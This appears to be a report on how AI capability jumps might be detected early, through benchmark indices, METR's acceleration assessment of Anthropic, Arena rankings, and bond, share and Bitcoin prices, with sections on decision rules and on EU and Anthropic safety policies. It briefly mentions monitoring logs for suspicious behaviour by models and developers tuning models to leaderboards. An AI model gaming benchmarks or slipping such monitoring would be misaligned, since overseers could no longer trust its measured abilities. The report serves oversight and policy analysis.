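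The public index never showed this jump, and Claude Mythos Preview is missing from Epoch AI's list of 1 September 2026. The first Anthropic model to set a record after Mythos Preview was Claude Fable 5, released nine weeks later, on 9 June. It scored 162.5, only half a point above the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April.

### What METR found at Anthropic

By autumn there were enough new models to revisit the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access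 to them.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
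| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The main figure is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic published in April, with the bend placed at Opus 4.5. Someone who trusted that number would have been about right seven months before METR's report. But the same document also included an estimate of 4.28, and the data available in April didn't show which was better. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because both figures include the high score of Claude Mythos Preview.

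As a rough check, Anthropic's best score on the public index rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until the release of Claude Fable 5, it rose by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. This ratio depends on the end date, because the average rate jumps when a new record is set and then falls until the next one. Claude Fable 5 was still Anthropic's best model on the index at the end of August, and counting the months after its release lowers the ratio to 1.3.

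METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the current acceleration is an early warning about future models.

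Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

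The redactions matter because the visible numbers allow a wide range of estimates. An estimate of 1.1 times would mean almost no change, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one. METR settled near 2 partly because of evidence that other researchers can't examine. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

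Even with that access, the assessment came about 13 months after the faster period began. That delay is shorter than the 20 months it took for the April 2024 bend to appear in the combined scores, but far longer than the simulation suggested.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon is easier to understand than an index because it is measured in hours of human work rather than points. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to how often a model succeeds on tasks of each length. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and those are becoming scarce. The ranges below come from METR results that Epoch AI compiled.

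| Model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 30 minutes | 14 to 59 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |

The upper limit is about twice the estimate for the first two models, but more than four times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so there were too few longer tasks to rule out a much higher value. A successor with four times the time horizon would still have been inside Claude Opus 4.5's range.

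The test had too few hard tasks for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could still measure the length of task that the model completed 80% of the time, because that requires only shorter tasks. This stricter measure will therefore stay usable for longer, but it will eventually have the same problem.

Writing harder tasks helps, but it can also create a false signal. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an earlier update, its estimate of the pace of progress rose, although the models were the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new, harder tasks, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. To separate a jump in AI capability from a change in the test, an observer also needs scores for some older models on the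 new tasks.

### Arena: early glimpses and inflated scores

Arena can give evidence of a model's strength before its release. Its users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and developers can enter unreleased models under code names. In late April 2024, users noticed an unusually strong model called "gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI had been testing early versions of GPT-4o on the site, and it presented the model on 13 May. Anyone following Arena therefore had about two weeks' notice.

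However, they had notice of a release, not a capability jump. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in Epoch AI's index, a new record by about one point but slightly below the trend at the time. Users' excitement about an anonymous model shows that they like its answers, and whether they like them depends on tone and formatting as well as ability.

A high rank can be misleading, as Llama 4 showed in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version released for download later ranked 32nd. In the index, that public version scored 133.0, compared with 144.6 for the leading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap of about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An official who had read the Arena rank as a jump by Meta could have caught the mistake by checking other tests.

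*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Developers could publish only the best result, which inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal models and normally distributed errors, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain is real, but a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much.

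The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes. A developer can use such data to train a model to win more votes without making it better at anything else. The resulting rise in the model's Arena score would look like a capability jump, but it would not appear on other benchmarks.

An index is harder to distort this way because it combines many tests. Ho and colleagues compared models' ability on benchmarks that developers advertise and on benchmarks they ignore. The difference was 0.12 units, or less than three months of average progress, and could easily have been due to chance. But combining tests also dilutes real jumps in a single skill. Claude models, for example, scored higher on a software test than their overall ability predicted, and lower on a test of recognizing places in images. A sudden gain in finding security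 flaws could justify emergency measures and still barely move an average over 38 benchmarks.

### Measuring before release

A developer can measure a model long before outsiders can. Anthropic's staff had a first version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. If Anthropic had tested that version immediately and shared the result with a government, officials could have known about the jump a month before Fortune's article. Epoch AI and METR tested the model before its release, but at that stage outside testers depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish.

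Internal testing could also show sooner whether a single high score marks a jump. A company can test unfinished versions and models it never releases, so it may get the second and third scores above the old trend line months before the public does. It can also monitor its own research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists three kinds of internal evidence that Anthropic used for a risk report in February 2026: tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models.

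The quality of such evidence depends on how the company collects it. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended adding evidence that would change earlier, before AI could fully automate research.

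Detecting a jump quickly is difficult even inside the company that builds the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for faster research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

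## Stock, bond and cryptocurrency prices around AI news

METR needed months of work and access to confidential data to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Financial prices react within hours, and anyone can follow them. But they depend on many things besides AI, so it is hard to tell what a change means. Economists have studied government bond prices for news about AI more systematically than any other financial price.

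### Why interest rates might reflect beliefs about AI

People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer a higher *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Rates should rise whether investors expect the change to be good or fatal.

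Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a threat to human survival would lower share prices.

If consumption growth is uncertain and roughly follows a bell curve, the real rate *r* is

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, Var is the variance of that growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. The term ρ combines impatience with the risk of extinction. In an example without uncertainty, Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the real rate.

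Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they fear they might end up poor. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth by one point but also raises its standard deviation from 2% to 20%. The last term of the formula grows from 0.02 points to 2 points, so the real rate falls by about one point even though investors expect faster growth.

Rates also respond only weakly to changes in the chance of a boom while that chance is low. Suppose growth will either stay at 1% for 30 years or jump to 30% for the last ten. With the values above, the 30-year real rate would be 2% if investors were sure of the first future and 11.7% if they were sure of the second. If they give the boom a 10% chance, the rate is only about 2.3%, and at 20% it is 2.7%. A bond is worth little to people who will be rich anyway, so its price mainly reflects the futures in which they won't be. Doubling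 the chance of a boom from 10% to 20% would thus raise the rate by less than 0.4 percentage points, and bond yields often move that much within two months for other reasons.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. Anyone who doubts that investors understand AI therefore can't treat a low rate as good evidence that transformative AI is far off.

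Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen about one percentage point from their lows of 2020 and 2021, a possible slow warning of AI progress, but the rise did not happen around the release of new models. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four such estimates during the three days around each of 26 AI model releases. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point).

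### Thirty releases and falling yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the yields on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it and holding it until it matures. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, average yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Inflation-protected bonds, whose yields are real rates, showed the same pattern.

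Yields move every day, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how easily chance could produce such a fall. In a *permutation test*, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, repeated this 5,000 times, and counted how often the result was as extreme as the real one. In a time-shift test, they kept the release dates but moved the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They ran both tests with windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release and corrected the results for the number of bonds they examined.

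They also divided the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. A release counted as "faster" if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after it, and as "slower" if the date moved later.

| Releases | Trading days each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
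| 17 "faster" | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The figure of 0.039 means random dates would give such an extreme result about 3.9% of the time. Testing two windows gives two chances of a striking result, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of the two figures. For all releases in the permutation test, this gives 0.078, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The figure for the "faster" releases is still below the limit, at 0.014.

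The fall in yields is concentrated in the "faster" group, as one would expect if bond investors were reacting to progress in AI. One group passing a test that the other fails does not prove that the two differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also made a more direct comparison by ranking the releases by the change in the Metaculus date and by the change in yields. The two rankings were clearly related over 15 days (corrected figure 0.003), but not over 30 (0.441).

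It is less clear why yields did not rise around the "slower" releases. One reason may be that these releases were not bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose on average around both kinds of release, by 0.5 points for "slower" ones and 1.3 points for "faster" ones.

The result holds up in several other checks. Leaving out any single date changes little, even the release of GPT-4, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, an important event for bonds. However, leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates can make the result for "faster" releases statistically insignificant. The fall remained significant for longer maturities when Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

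The split is less useful for early warning because nobody can know whether a release is "faster" until the Metaculus window closes three weeks later.

### The fall begins before the release

Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. If investors had learned about new models that early, bond prices would give two to three weeks' warning.

Some people see AI models before release. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days early, and government institutes in the US and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. But someone who knew a powerful model was coming would have better investments than government bonds, such as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 share index around the releases, and no unusual trading volume in government bonds.

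Leaks about release dates also seem to come later. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions an active prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release. The market's price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out.

Bond traders could also have picked up public clues. "gpt2-chatbot", an early version of GPT-4o, attracted attention on Arena about two weeks before GPT-4o was officially announced. If yields reacted to clues like that, they moved before the release but after the first public information, so the move was not an early warning in the strict sense.

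A more ordinary explanation is that many releases were close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and eight of those came within 15 trading days of an earlier one, so a fall in yields two weeks before one release may be a delayed reaction to the previous release. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases whose windows include that day, but this works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

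The choice of date also matters. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, while Christensen and Rudebusch use 11 December 2024, the date in Google's official changelog. A seven-week error in one of 30 dates won't overturn an average result, but it is much longer than the lead in question.

In the three-day windows around 26 model releases, Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of the long-run rate fell by an average of only about one basis point per release. Andrews and Farboodi found a larger fall in yields. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but most of the larger fall seems to have happened outside the days when investors learned of a release. Early leaks, slow reactions or unrelated news could explain this.

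### Why the average cannot serve as an alarm

Even if the pattern is real, an observer of bond yields can't use it to detect the next model. Suppose the yield on a ten-year bond usually changes by about six basis points a day, a typical figure for these years. Over 30 trading days, the changes add up to a standard deviation of about 33 basis points (6 × √30), so a fall of 15 basis points caused by one release can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. In an average over 30 releases, the standard deviation shrinks to about six basis points (33/√30), and a fall of 15 can be detected.

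An alarm set at a fall of 15 basis points would go off in half of the windows around releases, but also in about a third of ordinary windows. It would also come too late, since each window ends three weeks after the release. Using only the days before the release would shorten the delay but leave an even smaller effect to detect. The researchers could average across releases because they already knew the 30 dates, just as Dube and colleagues knew the dates of the CIA's secret decisions.

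### Open models and the wrong direction

Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that good news about AI should usually raise real rates, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell. An official relying on the theory would have been watching for a rise instead of a fall.

Björkegren's results make the pattern even harder to interpret. He added *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, and compared 23 of them with 24 closed models. In windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points for closed models and rose by roughly ten for open ones. Across all 47 models, the change was close to zero.

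Björkegren found that yields rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. If yields reacted to AI capability itself, powerful models of both kinds should move them in the same direction. He also found no meaningful difference in the reaction according to how well a model performed, how close it was to the best of its time, or which way the Metaculus date moved. The last result conflicts with the split between "faster" and "slower" releases. However, Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open. Björkegren's rises around open releases are also less certain than his falls around closed ones, and in some tests they are hard to distinguish from the general trend.

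There are several explanations for why good news about AI might lower yields.

| Explanation | Why yields would fall | Evidence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Investors expect to be poorer than they had thought, so they save more | Implies a loss of about 1.5 points of yearly growth over the 30 releases |
| Fewer extreme outcomes | Investors see less chance of extinction or of limitless abundance | Implies a fall of about 2.9 points in the yearly probability |
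| Unequal gains | AI enriches shareholders, while the people who mainly buy safe bonds expect to lose out | Works in a model, but hard to test with bond yields |
| More saving by the rich | Wealthy people gain most and save much of it | Compatible with faster growth |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth improves public finances | The price of insurance against a US default showed no consistent pattern |

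The first two explanations come from Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, in which everyone shares the same risks. They call the implied changes surprisingly large. Greater uncertainty, which would also lower yields, played little role in their calculations. The third explanation comes from *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026), which models growth rising from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Maresca warns against treating bond yields as a measure of what investors expect from AI.

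The same fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expect more from AI, less from AI, or a different division of the gains.

### Share prices: DeepSeek and a month's delay

A single share price can move enough to stand out without averaging. In the five cases below, though, the large move came after the first information became public.

| Case | First public information | Large price move | Delay |
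|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 on 26 December 2024, R1 on 20 January 2025 | Nvidia, 27 January 2025 | 32 days after V3, 7 after R1 |
| Anthropic's office plug-ins | 30 January 2026 | Software and legal publishers, 3 February | 4 days |
| Citrini's scenario | 22 February 2026 | Software and payment companies, 23 February | 1 day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fortune's article, evening of 26 March 2026 | Cybersecurity companies, 27 March | Less than a day |
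| Weaknesses in cryptography | US agencies' notices, 2 December 2026 | Bitcoin, 3 December | Less than a day |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model V3 on 26 December 2024. The accompanying paper put the cost of the main training run at about $5.6 million, a small sum for a model of that quality. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the method, and anyone could download both models.

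Nvidia's shares rose over the next three trading days, during which OpenAI and its partners announced plans for up to $500 billion of new data centres. The shares fell by 17% only on Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had climbed to the top of Apple's ranking of free apps in the US over the weekend. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day. The shares regained about 9% on Tuesday.

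The usual explanation for the fall is that investors feared developers would need fewer chips, but the low training cost behind that fear had been public for a month. R1 added information by showing that the cheap model could support strong reasoning, yet the large fall still came a week later. Most of that delay seems to have been because investors were slow to pay attention.

An alarm for unusual moves in Nvidia's share price would have gone off, since the fall was about five times the usual daily movement. An official could have inferred from it that many people had just read about DeepSeek, but someone who had read the V3 paper in December would already have known more.

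### The software sell-off of February 2026

Software shares fell several times in February 2026, which makes the month useful for studying false alarms. On 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its Cowork assistant to legal work and other office tasks. Shares in legal publishers and software companies dropped sharply on 3 February. The plug-ins packaged abilities that the models already had, so they were a new product but not a capability jump.

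On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional report, dated June 2028, in which AI had put so many office workers out of work that it caused an economic crisis. Shares in software and payment companies fell the next day. The podcast notes for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) call the Citrini report "famous but flawed". The report contained an argument but no new measurements of what AI could do.

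A fictional scenario can give investors a sound reason to sell if it points out a risk they had overlooked, but prices then fall because investors have changed their view of existing technology. The fall that Monday also had another possible cause. IBM's shares fell about 13% after Anthropic described how its models could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many of IBM's customers still use. An observer who saw only a technology share index could not have separated the effects of the scenario and Anthropic's news.

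Whether these falls count as false alarms depends on how long the observer waits for a jump. Fortune reported the existence of Claude Mythos Preview on 26 March, 51 days after the fall of 3 February and 31 days after that of 23 February. Both falls are false alarms with a 30-day window and hits with a 60-day window, so anyone who chose the window after seeing the dates could report a precision of either 0% or 100%. There is no sign that either fall had anything to do with the new model.

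### Looking for trades before the Mythos leak

Cybersecurity shares fell after Fortune's article about Claude Mythos Preview and again after the official announcement of 7 April, which suggests that investors had not fully accounted for the model in March. That may not have been a mistake, because they knew only that Anthropic considered the model exceptional and could not see its scores until April.

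Whether anyone traded before the leak is more important. Staff had an early version from 24 February, which left 23 trading days up to and including 26 March. If informed traders had sold cybersecurity shares in that time, share prices should have drifted down.

Such a drift would have been almost impossible to detect. In Kyle's model with one round of trading, the fall before the news is on average as large as the fall after it. For CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, the earlier fall would be about 5.5%. If such a share typically moves by 2.5% a day, the standard deviation of its return over 23 days is about 12%, and it would fall by at least 5.5% in roughly a third of 23-day periods even without insider trading. The price before the news therefore would not prove whether insiders had traded.

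A different problem with searching for abnormal days is that a reaction to public news can look like insider trading. Cybersecurity shares dropped on 20 February because investors were reacting to a tool Anthropic had just launched for finding security flaws in code. But the drop came four days before Anthropic gave its staff the early version, so someone working backwards from the leak could easily take it for insider trading. Records of who sold, or who bought options that pay off when a share falls, would be better evidence than prices, but regulators can see far more of those records than the public can.

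### Bitcoin and the weaknesses in cryptography

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, so its price should be unusually sensitive to news that AI can break codes. The price fell steeply amid such news in December 2026. The order of events is easy to get wrong because several announcements came close together.

| Date | Event | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
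| 4 November | No announcement | About $80,000 |
| A few days before 2 December | Anthropic warns that planned encryption standards may be too weak; the press reports similar doubts in the US government | Not reported |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls for faster upgrades; US agencies and eight technology companies issue statements in the evening | Close to $60,000 |
| 3 December | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, declares a "Code Red" | Low of $50,926 |
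| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announce that they have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Below $41,000 early that day |

Anthropic's earlier warning was about encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Coinbase responded that the finding did not affect the signatures Bitcoin uses today (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). In their broader statement of 2 December, the agencies said that AI's success with previously unsolved mathematical problems had real implications for digital security, but they gave few details (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*). The eight companies, which included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged everyone to move to the newer standards as soon as possible.

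By 7:13 the next morning in New York, Bitcoin had fallen 13%. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to the NSA's call, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). The head of the internet company Cloudflare also told users to assume that two common cryptographic methods were affected. Bitcoin uses one of them to sign transactions, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026).

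Bitcoin therefore fell a few hours after the public warning. An analyst who treated the joint statement of 5 December as the event would wrongly count the fall as a successful forecast made two days ahead. The agencies had already told the public that AI threatened existing cryptography. The joint statement added that two companies had each found actual weaknesses, but it withheld the details.

The decline before 2 December is more likely to have been a real warning. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price on 5 December was about half what it was on 4 November. So Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value in the four weeks before the NSA's notice, when some people at the AI companies and in the government may have known about the discoveries.

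But if Bitcoin typically moves by 2.5% a day, a fall of a quarter in 28 days is about two standard deviations. That would be unusual for a period chosen in advance, but journalists picked 4 November as the starting point in hindsight, because the price had halved since then. Bitcoin had also been falling since its peak the year before. And anyone worried about AI and cryptography had public reasons to sell, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The fall is therefore compatible with informed trading but poor evidence for it.

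*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) treats the $200 billion fall in cryptocurrencies as part of a pattern of alarm around AI breakthroughs. Bitcoin's fall was an accurate signal about AI, because the companies had found new weaknesses. It may still have been a false signal about Bitcoin, since the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and Roberts found no evidence that anyone had broken Bitcoin's encryption.

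The size of the fall in Bitcoin's price is a poor measure of the size of the advance, because the price also depends on how quickly Bitcoin's users can agree on an upgrade. Tangermann quotes an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein who compared the price to a prediction market on whether that upgrade will come before quantum computers do. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000 because it feared Bitcoin's decentralized management would slow the upgrade.

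Traders also reacted to a misleading clue. On 2 December, somebody moved 200 bitcoins, worth over $10 million, out of four wallets that had been inactive for 17 years. Anyone could see the transfers on Bitcoin's public ledger, and they looked much like what a thief would have left after breaking the old wallets' cryptography. But the coins went to a more modern type of wallet, so Roberts concludes that an early owner was probably moving them to safety.

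## How governments and AI companies could act on a signal

An official who sees an abnormal shift in a forecast about AI has to choose between acting at once and checking the signal first. The choice depends on how likely the signal is to be right, how much harm the action would prevent and what drawbacks it has. Anyone alarmed by the transfers of old bitcoins had a similar choice, and could have looked up where the coins went before selling.

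### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and prevents damage worth *L* if it does. With a probability *p* of the event, acting saves *pL* on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C/L

If salting the roads costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of accidents on a freezing night, a city should do it whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. *L* includes only the damage the action prevents. If nobody could fix their software in time, an urgent call to fix it has a small *L*, however dangerous the new model is.

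Suppose an alarm about a capability jump is right one time in four, which is close to the 26.5% precision that Fan and colleagues measured for Polymarket's deadline ladders, although those concerned geopolitical events. The costs and losses below are invented.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the jump is real | Worth doing above | Average gain per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company questions | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4% | $105,000 |
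| Convene specialist staff | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% | $150,000 |
| Run extra tests | $300,000 | $2 million | 15% | $200,000 |
| Halt deployment for a month | $300 million | $500 million | 60% | −$175 million |

The first three steps are worth their cost even though three in four alarms are false. But halting deployment at every alarm would cost $1.2 billion over four alarms and prevent only $500 million of damage, because on average just one of the four would be real.

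An alarm is useful only if it changes the decision. In the data from Fan and colleagues, about 2% of days without an alarm were followed by an event within a week. A step worth taking at a 2% chance of an event should be routine, and one that needs a 60% chance has to wait for better evidence, so the alarm matters for the steps in between.

This also limits the argument that AI could do so much damage that any warning justifies drastic action. If a halt would prevent $300 billion of damage, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, but it is then also worthwhile on days without an alarm. The decision depends almost entirely on the damage estimate, and watching prices adds little.

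Tests are worth more than the table shows, because they improve the next decision. Suppose they detect 90% of real jumps and wrongly report one in 10% of the other cases. Out of 20 alarms, five are real and 15 false, so the tests come back positive about six times, 4.5 of them for real jumps. The probability of a real jump after a positive test is therefore 75%, which is enough to justify the halt. But if the tests take two weeks and the signal came three days before the release, the result arrives too late to prevent much.

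### Forecasts in the EU's rules

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already connects aggregate forecasts to safety planning. It gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, drafted by independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, says companies should define *systemic risk tiers*, which are risk levels that require progressively stronger safeguards. Each company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

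The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. The estimate "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", so using these sources is optional. The phrase "produced with other providers" could apply to the whole list or only to "other estimates". If it applies to the whole list, the Code is referring to forecasts that AI companies make together, rather than a Metaculus median. Elsewhere, the Code lists forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, among the ways to gather information about a risk.

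Companies must send these documents unredacted to the European AI Office, which oversees the rules, within five business days of confirming them. The office could therefore compare estimates from several companies whose staff know about unreleased models. If three companies moved their estimated dates a year earlier, that would be much stronger evidence than a similar shift in a thinly traded contract.

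The weakness is that these estimates may rarely change. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer fits, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The provision on timelines doesn't require anyone to respond when an outside forecast shifts. METR (2025) has published a model framework for companies, based mainly on the Code.

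### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, goes further, because a forecast alone can set off its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

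- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
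- Continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. At twice the rate, that scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

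On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company relied on its forecasts for future models and its general pace of progress, not on measurements of its existing models. Earlier versions of the filing show why it makes sense to take expectations into account. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

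The measured acceleration was very close to the twofold threshold. Anthropic reported in August that it was below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version of the report. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the acceleration had not crossed the threshold by July.

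Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write reports for review by at least one outside expert. Its more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

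An expectation can trigger action earlier than a measurement, but outsiders can't check it in the same way. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so nobody outside can score the forecast later. Anthropic could solve this without revealing secrets by giving the numbers to an auditor, who would publish a year later how accurate they had been.

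### Market odds as intelligence

Armed forces have long looked for signs of a coming attack, such as troop movements or the evacuation of diplomats. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* describes prediction markets as a new source of such signs. According to The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence*, an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin had already proposed using Polymarket data when assessing national security threats.

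Atlas Institute (2026) is more cautious and argues that officials should treat market odds like any other public source and never base a major decision on them. Its example is the August 2025 peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which traders had put at about 70% while press reports described hesitation on both sides. One correct forecast is weak evidence, but the advice agrees with the cost-loss rule, since a price that is often wrong can justify further inquiry without justifying a major decision.

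Officials may not use a forecast even when they have one. American intelligence agencies had an internal prediction market, and Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials to find out why it had so little influence. The explanations they examined included that such forecasts are too cumbersome for urgent reports, that people distrust algorithms they don't fully understand, and that analysts gain nothing professionally by citing a crowd. Some officials may also doubt that precise probabilities help with important decisions. An AI alarm would face the same obstacles if each official could decide at the time whether to take it seriously.

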